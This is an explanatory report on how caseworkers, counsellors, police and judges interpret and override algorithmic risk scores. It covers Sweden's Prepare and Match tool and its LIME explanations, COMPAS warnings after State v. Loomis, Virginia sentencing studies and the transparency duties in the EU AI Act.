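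Larimer provides some evidence that staff can learn to choose their overrides better. Without the tool, children who would have received the top score of 20 but whom staff screened out later had hospital harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When staff could see the scores, they screened out top-scoring children about as often, but later harm among those children was 0.44 standard deviations lower, though this evidence is tentative (p = 0.071). Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring staff to investigate every child who scored 20 would have increased investigations by a fifth, with comparatively little further reduction in harm.

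## Sweden's job-seeker model and the explanations shown to caseworkers

From 2020, caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service saw ten factors, listed in order of importance, next to each recommendation about a job seeker. One of Allegheny County's call screeners wanted a list like this, but some of the Swedish caseworkers still called their tool a black box.

The recommendation is about Prepare and Match, a programme in which job seekers get training or guidance from a provider they choose. Berman (2024), in *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, and Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, used agency reports, emails and interviews to work out how the tool operates, because the agency refused them access to the model. Both papers describe the first version of the programme, which went national in 2021. A second version began in April 2023.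 De Fine Licht (2025), in *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, still describes the tool in the present tense, but this is weak evidence that caseworkers use the same model today.

### From a record to a recommendation

The core of the tool is a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of small calculations, so the effect of one input can depend on all the others. The agency trained it on 1.1 million profiles collected over ten years, each describing one job seeker at one moment. The network uses 26 variables, some about the person, such as age, gender, education and earlier unemployment, and others about the postal area, such as local income and unemployment.

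For each person, the network estimates the probabilities of 14 future employment situations. The tool estimates the person's chance of work by adding only two of these probabilities, one for a permanent job and one for a fixed-term or part-time job within six months. For example, if the two were 22% and 18% (invented figures), the estimated chance of work would be 40%.

The tool then combines this chance with the number of days the person has been unemployed so far. The agency's thresholds sort the combinations into three results. People who are "too near" the job market should manage with minor help, such as digital services. People who are "too far" from it need further investigation and more intensive support. Those in between are "suitable" for Prepare and Match. Berman and his colleagues give several examples:

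| Estimated chance of work | Time unemployed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Two weeks | Too near |
| 50% | 500 days | Suitable |
| 45% | Long-term | Too far, but close to the threshold |
| 5% | Long-term | Too far |

One person with a 40% chance of work can be too near the job market while another with a 45% chance is too far from it. This looks like a mistake unless you know that the network's estimate ignores how long the person's current unemployment has lasted, even though that is the best single predictor. Berman and colleagues compare this to estimating someone's risk of dementia without considering their age. A caseworker who didn't know this could easily mistake the "chance of work" for the person's actual chance.

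The thresholds also depend on budgets and on how many people the agency wants in the programme. The agency adjusts them from time to time, so a job seeker can move from "suitable" to "too far" even if nothing about her or the network has changed. Close to a threshold, the tool sometimes reverses the result at random so that the agency can study the programme's effects. In those cases, none of the ten factors on the screen is the reason for the result.

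The network predicts who will find work, but it does not estimate whether Prepare and Match would help them. The agency has decided that people with a moderate need for support should get this programme.

### What caseworkers could see and override

Caseworkers saw the result and the ten factors, but not the estimated chance or the thresholds. They couldn't tell the last two people in the table apart, although overriding the result would be much easier to justify for the one at 45%.

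Under the guidelines, caseworkers were to follow the tool's recommendation in most cases, and overriding it was difficult. To offer a place to someone the tool had classed as too near to or too far from the labour market, they had to contact a special working group, and some were reluctant to do so because the group rarely granted exceptions. They had more freedom to withhold a place the tool had recommended, and were not supposed to offer one if the job seeker expected to be out of unemployment within three months. Under an earlier Swedish system, caseworkers were asked to consider the recommendation carefully but also to use their professional judgement.

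It is hard to know whether more freedom would have led to better decisions. The agency tested the tool on past cases. It counted "too near" as correct if the person had work six months later, and "suitable" or "too far" as correct if they did not. By this measure the tool was right 68% of the time, compared with 57% for a random baseline. Classing everybody as needing support would have been right 82% of the time, since most registered job seekers don't find work within six months, but the agency couldn't afford to do that. The agency has published no figures on how well the tool separates "suitable" from "too far", although a mistake there can also deny someone a place.

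The tool was also much more accurate for people with disabilities (81%) than for young people (56%). The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because the tool classed about 79% of the disabled job seekers who found work as needing support. Nobody gave caseworkers these figures, so they had no reason to be more sceptical about recommendations for young people.

Caseworkers also made errors when the agency asked them to predict how long people would take to find a job. They identified only about 10% of those who would be unemployed for a long time. A simple statistical model identified about 60%, though it raised more false alarms (15%, against 3% for caseworkers). Adding caseworkers' ratings of motivation and social skills to that model did not improve it. This suggests that overriding a recommendation based on an impression of someone's motivation might not help much.

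When the Danish employment service trained a model on both official records and job seekers' answers to questions, the best predictor was how long the job seekers themselves expected to be unemployed. The Swedish model doesn't use this information, so a job seeker's own forecast might sometimes be decisive enough to justify overriding the model's recommendation. One Swedish manager objected that assessments should rest on facts the agency knows, "not on what we ask the person", and people could give misleading answers to get a place.

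### How LIME chooses the factors

The agency ranked most of the factors with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME changes the inputs, records how the output changes, and fits a simpler model to the results, without examining the network's internal calculations.

Suppose the network estimates that a 58-year-old woman in a town with few jobs has a 20% chance of finding work. (The numbers are invented.) LIME creates altered copies of her record, one with a more typical age, one with a more typical town, and one with both. It runs each copy through the network to get a new estimate. It gives more weight to copies that more closely resemble her real record, because the aim is to describe how the network makes estimates for people like her.

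Next, LIME fits a simple model that begins with a starting value and adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each factor. It chooses the starting value and the points to minimize the weighted sum of squared errors. A real application would use many more copies and factors, but four records are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Record | Network's estimate | Weight | Simple model's estimate |
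|---|---|---|---|
| Her real record | 20% | 1 | 18.7% |
| Age changed | 32% | 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Town changed | 24% | 0.5 | 26.7% |
| Both changed | 48% | 0.25 | 42.7% |

The best-fitting simple model starts at 42.7%, then subtracts 16 points for her age and 8 for her town. LIME therefore ranks age first and town second.

The ranking is right in this case, but the sizes are wrong. If she moved to a typical town, the network's estimate would rise by 4 points, from 20% to 24%, not by 8. In this invented network, the town matters much more for someone of a typical age, changing the estimate by 16 points. A simple model that gives each factor one fixed number can't represent this difference, so its number for the town falls in between.

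Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model did. LIME's explanations are only approximately faithful, and other methods can give different answers. A popular alternative called SHAP adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. In the example, her age lowers the estimate by 24 points if SHAP adds it first and by 12 if it adds it last, for an average of 18. Her town lowers it by 16 or 4, for an average of 10. The methods now give three different figures for the effect of her town, 4, 8 and 10 points. The arithmetic is correct in each case, and the figures differ because each method answers a slightly different question.

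The two methods at least agree on the order of the factors when there are only two, but they may not when there are 26 variables, many of them related to each other. Berman cites research showing that such methods often disagree about which factors matter most, and that LIME can produce different explanations when run twice on the same prediction.

### Why a ranked list is hard to use

Swedish caseworkers didn't see LIME's numbers. They saw the names of the factors in order, without their size or direction.

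Another example is a 30-year-old man in a city with plenty of vacancies. His age adds 16 points to his estimated chance and his city adds 8, but many smaller disadvantages bring it down to 20%. His list, like the woman's, has age first and place of residence second, even though moving to a typical place would improve her estimate and probably worsen his.

Even a caseworker who knew that the woman's town counted against her couldn't tell whether moving would change her result. Moving would raise her estimate to 24%, which is enough if the threshold for her length of unemployment is 22%, but not if it is 30%. The caseworker would also need to know the size of the effect and how far the woman's estimate is from the threshold.

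The Swedish list could also mislead because LIME explained the network's estimate, whereas caseworkers wanted to understand the tool's final result. Berman gives the example of a 50-year-old with a 40% chance of work who has been unemployed for two weeks. The tool classes this person as too near the job market. If age lowered the estimate considerably, it appears among the important factors, and the caseworker will naturally assume that it helps explain why the person is "too near". In fact, age counted against that result, but the short spell of unemployment outweighed it.

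The agency had programmed the tool to list unemployment duration first for everybody. The ranking didn't come from LIME, since duration wasn't among the network's inputs. Duration affects the result less as it gets longer, so for people who have been out of work for years, the network's estimate probably matters more. The letters to job seekers still introduced the top four factors with the words "in your case", and caseworkers had instructions not to edit this text.

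Another Swedish agency, the Social Insurance Agency, gives its own staff a contrasting example. Someone who receives half compensation for sickness has been working 24 hours a week, which is more than half-time, so the benefit falls to a quarter. The explanation includes the relevant fact and the limit, and it is obvious what would have led to a different decision. An official can check whether the person really worked 24 hours. A Prepare and Match letter might describe such a factor as "working time", which gives the official much less to check.

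The lists did not satisfy the people who used them. Berman and colleagues draw on 15 interviews from 2021 with caseworkers, managers and strategists. One caseworker felt that a lot was going on behind the scenes and said, "I absolutely think it is a black box." A strategist said that staff could tell people which inputs the tool used but not why it had made a specific decision. In a separate evaluation, a caseworker described discussing puzzling results with colleagues, much as Allegheny's call screeners did.

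The agency responded with a document on how the model works. In it, the agency explained, for example, that people with less education and people in areas with high unemployment are somewhat further from the job market. These statements are easier to understand than a ranked list because they show the direction of each factor's effect. But they also imply that a factor always has the same effect, when in a neural network the effect can vary from person to person. In the invented example above, the town made a difference of 4 points for one person and 16 for another.

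The agency could easily fix some of these problems without replacing the network. It could show caseworkers the estimated chance, the thresholds and the direction of each factor, and let them see how changing an input affects the output. It had also tested simpler models that need no separate explanation method, and one of them was 74% accurate, better than the network.

### The case for explaining recommendations

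Better explanations could help officials catch a model's mistakes. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) draws on experience with more than a hundred public-sector projects. In one example, a model flags homes for lead hazards and is wrong about 70% of them. An inspector who could see why the model flagged each home might skip those it flagged for irrelevant reasons.

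Explanations might also help officials decide what to do. Some American police departments use models to identify officers at risk of misconduct. If an officer's score is high because of repeated assignments to stressful incidents, a supervisor might try changing the assignments first. The factors that raise a score do not necessarily cause misconduct, so the supervisor would still have to judge whether the change is likely to work.

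Swedish law requires a clear statement of reasons for decisions that significantly affect someone, and Berman and his colleagues doubt that the Prepare and Match letters meet this requirement. A caseworker can hardly defend a decision to a job seeker, or correct it, without knowing what it was based on.

Child-protection staff seem to want explanations mainly when they disagree with a model. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied the problems child-welfare screeners have with predictions, including what to do when a prediction conflicts with their own judgment. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the senior researcher, explains in MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* that such experts want to know why a prediction differs from what they expected, but don't necessarily want to learn how machine learning works.

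These are good reasons to think explanations could help, but they don't show that explanations do help. Amarasinghe and colleagues themselves note that researchers had mostly tested explanation methods on standard datasets and with online volunteers, so the methods' value in real decisions was unclear.

### Job counsellors who saw six factors

A field experiment in a European employment service provides some of the best evidence. The researchers don't name the country, but the counsellors' screens were in Portuguese. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres used a machine-learning model that rated each new job seeker's risk of being unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high. The researchers randomly chose three centres where the 79 counsellors would also see factor explanations. The 77 counsellors at the other three saw only the rating and the risk score.

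The explanations were more informative than the Swedish ones. They used SHAP to select six factors and showed whether each one raised or lowered the risk. For a high rating, counsellors saw the six factors that had raised the risk most. For a medium rating, they saw three that raised it and three that lowered it. Counsellors could then keep or replace the model's rating, and they recorded their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers checked what had happened to the job seekers.

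In *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) found that the explanations made counsellors slightly more confident but had a negligible effect, on average, on the quality of their decisions. Two later analyses of the same experiment suggest that the explanations did some harm that does not show up in the average.

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, examined whether counsellors' confidence depended on how well an explanation matched their own theory of who struggles to find work. They took that theory to be the seven characteristics that best predicted counsellors' final ratings, such as age and receipt of a certain subsidy, and counted how many of the six factors in each explanation matched it. Explanations with four or more matches raised confidence by 0.28 points relative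 to explanations with none, but by only 0.03 points relative to those with up to two.

An explanation that matches a counsellor's beliefs can be a poor reason for confidence. The explanation lists factors that influenced the model, but counsellors can easily misread them as causes of unemployment. A counsellor who already believes that employers avoid older people may take "aged over 56" as independent confirmation, when it only means that age raised this model's estimate. One weakness of the analysis is that counsellors gave their final ratings after seeing the model's, so their apparent "own theory" partly reflects the model.

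The other analysis, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), looked at what happened when an explanation contradicted counsellors' beliefs. The clearest conflict was over college education. The model tended to associate a degree with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, whereas counsellors tended to lower the risk ratings of people who had one.

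The researchers examined 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk. Counsellors who saw an explanation that did not mention college were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who saw no explanation. The gap widened by 10.4 points, to about 14, when the explanation mentioned college. For this larger gap, the comparison group was counsellors who saw no explanation but handled similar cases in which it would have mentioned college.

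Most of the loss in accuracy came from overrides. Among counsellors who saw no explanations, overriding a high rating in one of these college cases was associated with accuracy about 16 points lower than keeping it. Among those who saw "college" on the list, the difference was about 28 points. The researchers think a surprising factor draws attention away from the rest of the file. A counsellor might see that the model counts a degree as a disadvantage, conclude that the model must be wrong, and overlook the person's age and long absence from work.

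If so, the explanation gave counsellors a way to look for mistakes, as its supporters hope, but what they took for a mistake was often not one. A strange-looking factor can mean that the model has picked up a meaningless pattern or a real one that the official didn't know about, and the list of factors doesn't help the official tell which.

Differences between the centres could explain part of the 3.5-point gap, because there were only 20 ways to choose three of the six. They are less likely to explain the extra 10.4 points, which come from comparing different cases within the same centres. The pandemic also began during the experiment and may have changed graduates' prospects. The researchers accept that in other circumstances counsellors' beliefs could contain useful information that the model lacks, and then the same conflict could improve decisions.

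### Police officers and advice they already agreed with

The explanations shown to the job counsellors were lists of factors. An experiment with Dutch police officers tested explanations closer to the reasons a colleague might give. For *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) sent an online survey to about 400 officers, of whom 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios. The scenarios involved a suspect fleeing after a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to choose between two places to wait, and a mock AI system recommended one.

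The researchers had interviewed police officers beforehand to find out which place most would choose. In the robbery scenario, most would choose the place near the motorway, since robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system recommended either this place or the other one at random, with or without an explanation. Its explanation for the motorway was that robbery suspects often flee that way. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages over 294 completed scenarios.

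| Recommendation | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The place officers were expected to prefer | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other place | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the recommendation more when it matched professional intuition, by an estimated 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). The estimated increase in trust from explanations was 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant (interval −0.13 to 0.40). Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation.

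The results don't fully support Selten and colleagues' conclusion that even well-explained advice will struggle to change officers' minds. The interval for the effect of explanations includes effects as large as the estimated effect of agreeing with the officer, and the averages weakly suggest that explanations may help a little when the advice is unexpected. A larger study could settle this. The experiment also doesn't show whether officers were wrong to prefer advice they agreed with, because it measured trust and its scenarios had no outcome to show which place was right. If officers' intuition about escape routes is good, they should trust a system less when it recommends an unlikely one.

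The same tendency is more worrying when an official's belief is a prejudice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following a model's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed. A caseworker who suspects immigrants of fraud might accept a high fraud score for an immigrant but question the same score for somebody else. The caseworker's review would then make the decisions less fair, even if the scores were unbiased.

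Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI*, cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc as showing that public-sector decision-makers are prone to selective adherence, particularly when they are under mental strain or have an incentive to pass on responsibility. The evidence about officials is more mixed. In the second of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's three Dutch experiments, 904 participants followed advice more when it matched a stereotype, but this was equally true of advice from a human expert. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, the pattern did not appear. The third experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

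### What might make an explanation more useful

The studies differ on how strongly officials favour advice that fits their beliefs, but none found that factor explanations improved officials' decisions. Only the job-counsellor experiment could compare decisions with later outcomes, and it tested only one way of presenting the factors. Explanations may still be worth providing for other reasons, such as letting a job seeker point out that the agency has the wrong address.

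Wan and colleagues (2024) suggest that counsellors needed to know why the model associated college with a higher risk, which would have meant telling them about its training. Such an explanation would address the disagreement directly. For example, if graduates in the training data had mostly been looking for work in a shrinking profession, a counsellor could ask whether this graduate was too. But developers often don't know why a model has learned a pattern, and the experiment didn't test whether knowing the reason would have helped.

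They also suggest giving counsellors feedback. The counsellors in the experiment never learned which of their ratings turned out to be right, so someone who repeatedly lowered graduates' ratings by mistake had no way of finding out.

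## Warnings to judges in Wisconsin and the duty to inform officials in EU law

Since 2016, Wisconsin judges who see a risk score before sentencing someone must also see a written list of the model's weaknesses. These warnings describe the model in general and don't explain particular scores, unlike the lists of factors that job counsellors saw. Judges decide how much weight to give the model. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to supply test results and agencies to put trained people in charge, though most of these duties don't apply yet.

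### The case of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards, and he pleaded guilty to two of the less severe charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and using a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included results from COMPAS, a risk and needs assessment by the company Northpointe. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10 on three risk scales, and Loomis scored high on all of them.

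*Responses to Study Committee's Questions* (Jackson, 2016) explained the scales to Wisconsin legislators on behalf of the state's Department of Corrections. The scales estimate how likely someone is to be arrested for any new crime, be arrested for a violent crime, or miss a court hearing. At the sentencing, the prosecutor cited all three scores, including a "high pre-trial risk". But a man's tendency to miss hearings has little bearing on how long to imprison him after he has been convicted.

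The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The sentence was six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis challenged the court's use of COMPAS on the ground that he couldn't check its accuracy, because Northpointe treats the model's weights as a trade secret. He could see 21 of the answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests, but not how much each one counted. The judge knew no more than he did. A defence expert pointed out that the judge didn't know whether the model was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

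In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent. The justices reasoned that Loomis could have corrected any wrong answers and argued against the scores, and that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without them. The justices didn't understand the model well either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the tool, which she called a mistake.

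### Considering a score without relying on it

The court let judges consider COMPAS when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and what conditions to set. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor on community supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

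These rules seem hard for a judge to follow exactly. Diverting someone from prison is a decision about whether they go to prison. There is also little point in reading a score that never changes the decision. But if a judge is evenly torn between probation and prison and a high score leads them to choose prison, the score has determined the outcome. The judge can still list respectable reasons for prison, since both options had good reasons behind them.

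The judge in Loomis said the scores reinforced a conclusion already drawn from the other evidence. Child-protection teams in Douglas County used their scores in much the same way, accepting those that matched their own views.

### The five cautions

The court required five cautions in any background report that contains a COMPAS assessment. Each is reasonable, but a judge would need to know more to act on it.

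| Caution | What a judge would still need to know |
|---|---|
| Northpointe has not disclosed how COMPAS weighs factors or determines scores | Whether the score already reflects a fact in the file, such as 12 earlier arrests |
| Scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual | How many people in the group reoffend, and how this person differs from them |
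| Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher-risk | How large the disparity is, and whether it exists in Wisconsin |
| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring | Whether scores in Wisconsin tend to be too high or too low |
| Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing | Which sentencing questions the score can help to answer |

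The caution about groups can easily mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 people with the highest score are arrested again within two years. A judge can't tell whether the person in court is one of the 60, but 60% is still a sensible starting estimate of the chance that this person will be arrested again. A judge who ignores the score and thinks "he has been arrested 12 times, so he'll probably do it again" is also generalizing from a group, in this case people with many arrests.

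So the caution is a reason to look for facts that set this person apart, not to assume that their risk is lower than the score suggests. Finding those facts is easier with some knowledge of what affects the score. The court quoted an example from the Department of Corrections. Someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. A judge who knew this wouldn't mistake a high violence score for evidence of a violent past, but the court didn't include the example in the required cautions.

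The caution about Wisconsin's population combines two issues, norming and validation. Norming turns a raw total into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the totals of a reference group. If a man's total is higher than 75% of a national group's but only 55% of a Wisconsin group's, the same answers would give him an 8 on the national norms and a 6 on the Wisconsin norms. Validation checks whether people with higher scores reoffend more often, which requires following them up.

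The caution's statement about a national sample was already out of date for new assessments when the court ruled in July 2016. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016) announced a switch to Wisconsin norm groups from 25 January. The old groups came from six other states, while the new group for the most common assessment contained 76,776 assessments from Wisconsin. The department did not apply the new norms to earlier assessments, so the caution was still correct for those. But a judge reading it in the case of someone assessed that spring would have been wrongly told that the score compared the defendant with a national sample. The rest of the caution still applied, because switching norms changes people's scores but doesn't show how well those scores match what people later do. The court asked for the cautions to be updated as evidence changed.

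The memo also helps clarify how COMPAS used gender, which the lawyers in the case couldn't settle. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. The new norm groups were separate for each gender, so a woman's score of 8 means that her total is high for a woman. Since women reoffend less often on average, her 8 may mean a lower risk than a man's 8, which would be useful for a judge to know.

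A judge who is told, accurately, that nobody has validated a model still doesn't know which way to adjust its scores. The court had more useful evidence available in a 2010 California study, which found that COMPAS's general recidivism scale reached 0.70, the conventional standard for such tools, but that the violence scale scored below that. The 0.70 is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A judge who knew about the study could reasonably give the violence score less weight than the general one.

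The caution about race is the hardest to act on. The American news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants in a Florida county as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A judge who lowered Black defendants' scores to compensate would be basing the sentence partly on race, and defendants have a constitutional right not to be sentenced on that basis. The judge could still trust the score less for everyone, but would not know how much less.

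### No evidence that the cautions changed sentences

*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicted that the warnings would do little to make judges more sceptical. It argued that the warnings did not convey how strong the criticisms were, that judges lacked the information to adjust for those criticisms, and that judges were under pressure to use such tools. It also raised the risk of anchoring, in which a number influences people's later judgements even when they know it is weak evidence. A judge who sees an unexpectedly high score might impose a longer sentence without noticing the score's influence.

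The prediction is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on real sentencing decisions. A proper test would compare similar Wisconsin cases before and after the ruling, or cases in which judges saw the cautions with cases in which they didn't. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* tested the cautions on lay people in a laboratory and found that they changed estimates of risk but not decisions about bail.

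The closest thing to field evidence is a bachelor's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024). It found in Wisconsin corrections data that people with higher COMPAS risk levels were more likely to return to prison but did not, on average, receive longer sentences. This pattern would appear if judges obeyed the ban on using scores to set the severity of a sentence, but also if they had never paid much attention to the scores, or if some serious crimes carry long sentences but are rarely repeated. The data can't distinguish between these explanations without a comparison from before 2016.

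### How judges in Virginia used risk scores

There is better evidence on how judges use risk scores in general. In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk assessment for people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences, aiming to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of jail or prison. Unlike COMPAS, it is a public checklist. Staff add up points for things like age, employment and earlier convictions. If the total is below a cutoff, they tick a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the judge's cover sheet. Judges can find the exact score by leafing through the worksheets, but these don't show how many people with that score reoffend.

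*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff, who were recommended for diversion, with those just above it, who were not. The two groups should otherwise be almost identical, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges clearly took notice of the recommendation, although they diverted fewer than half of the people who received it.

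Low-risk defendants received shorter sentences, but others received longer ones, so total incarceration didn't change. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise report no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration.

One reason may be that the checklist isn't very accurate. It scored 0.579 on the measure on which COMPAS's general scale scored 0.70 in California. In their *Online Appendix*, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) built a more complex learned model with many more inputs, and it reached only 0.591. The defendants had all committed nonviolent offences and were fairly similar, which makes it hard for any model to distinguish between them. A judge who knew about the low accuracy might reasonably treat the tick as weak evidence, but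 nothing on the cover sheet indicates it.

Another reason is that judges had goals besides preventing crime. Young people reoffend more often, so the checklist gives them higher scores, but courts have traditionally considered them less culpable. Among defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence, young people received sentences about 23% shorter than older people. The risk assessment raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but would have raised it by 15 points if judges had always followed its recommendations.

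Telling these judges more about the model would probably not have changed their minds about young defendants. They could accept that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still think prison was the wrong punishment. They also used their discretion in a less defensible way. In the same comparison, they gave Black defendants sentences about 12% longer than those given to other defendants with the same score and recommended sentence.

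Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. That study also found that people the tool recommended for alternatives to jail received less jail time, and it found signs of discrimination against Black offenders. The reduction for low-risk offenders is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall change, because in their study judges gave higher-risk offenders more jail time.

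Virginia's separate assessment for sex offenders could only extend the recommended range of sentences upwards, yet sentences fell on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low risk score gives judges political cover, because they can point to it if someone they release commits another crime.

Research on bail hearings, where judges decide whether to release people before trial, gives some support to this idea. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks that recommendations may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, apart from any information they give about risk. Written cautions about a model's accuracy would do little to reduce that effect, and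 might even give judges who want to be lenient less protection from blame.

### Which overrides improve bail decisions

Bail decisions give a clearer test of judges' overrides than sentencing decisions do, because they depend more on predicting what a defendant will do and less on what the defendant deserves. They are still difficult to evaluate, because researchers can see whether a defendant released against a model's advice commits another crime, but not what a defendant detained against its advice would have done if released.

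Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to handle these missing outcomes. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

This is awkward for the Wisconsin court, which expected judges to use their discretion to correct for the weaknesses of COMPAS. But the successful 10% show that it is possible. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. That fits Meehl's example of the broken leg. A judge may have a good reason to depart from the score after learning that a defendant has just entered residential treatment,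 but probably not after remembering last month's shocking case.

A general warning would encourage both judges to doubt the score. Telling them what the model omits, or how their own past overrides turned out, might help more.

### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for systems with "high-risk" uses. These include assessing people's eligibility for public benefits, helping police estimate the risk that someone will reoffend, and helping judges interpret facts and law. Some duties fall on the provider, who develops the system, and others on the deployer, who uses it. A public body that builds its own model can be both. The Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, such as the savings calculation for Universal Credit.

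Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe the training data and how well the system works for particular groups. The provider of a tool like COMPAS would have to give test results, not just warn that studies had "raised questions". An agency could learn from those results that the violence scale was weaker than the general one. The article doesn't require the provider to publish the model's weights.

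Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it is working badly, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much understanding is enough.

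Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement could matter a great deal in an office like the Swedish one, where caseworkers needed a special group's permission to offer a place against the tool's advice. It would be hard to argue that those caseworkers had the authority to oversee the tool, although the agency might reply that the special group did.

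However, the instructions go to the agency, and the Act doesn't specify which parts the agency must pass on to each caseworker. Allegheny County had published detailed documentation while its call screeners were still guessing at the model's inputs. Under the Act, an agency could also leave its caseworkers guessing, unless regulators or courts decide that staff who can't name a model's main inputs lack the necessary competence.

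Article 86 gives a person who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Officials would therefore need to know how a score had affected their decision. Saying that they considered the score along with everything else might satisfy the Wisconsin court, but it would explain very little about the score's role.

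These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many of their existing systems comply. Article 86 was not itself postponed, but it depends on the postponed rules about which systems count as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

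### Dun & Bradstreet and "meaningful information"

EU data-protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court had to decide what that meant.

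The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a company might explain that it would have accepted her with one fewer unpaid bill.

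An explanation like this gives the direction and size of a factor's influence, which Sweden's ranked lists left out, but it still wouldn't show whether the model was right. A bill might determine whether a customer is accepted or refused even if it is a weak predictor of whether the customer will pay.

The court also handled secrecy differently than Wisconsin did. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. In Wisconsin, nobody in the courtroom could see how COMPAS calculated its scores, and the remedy was to warn judges about this.

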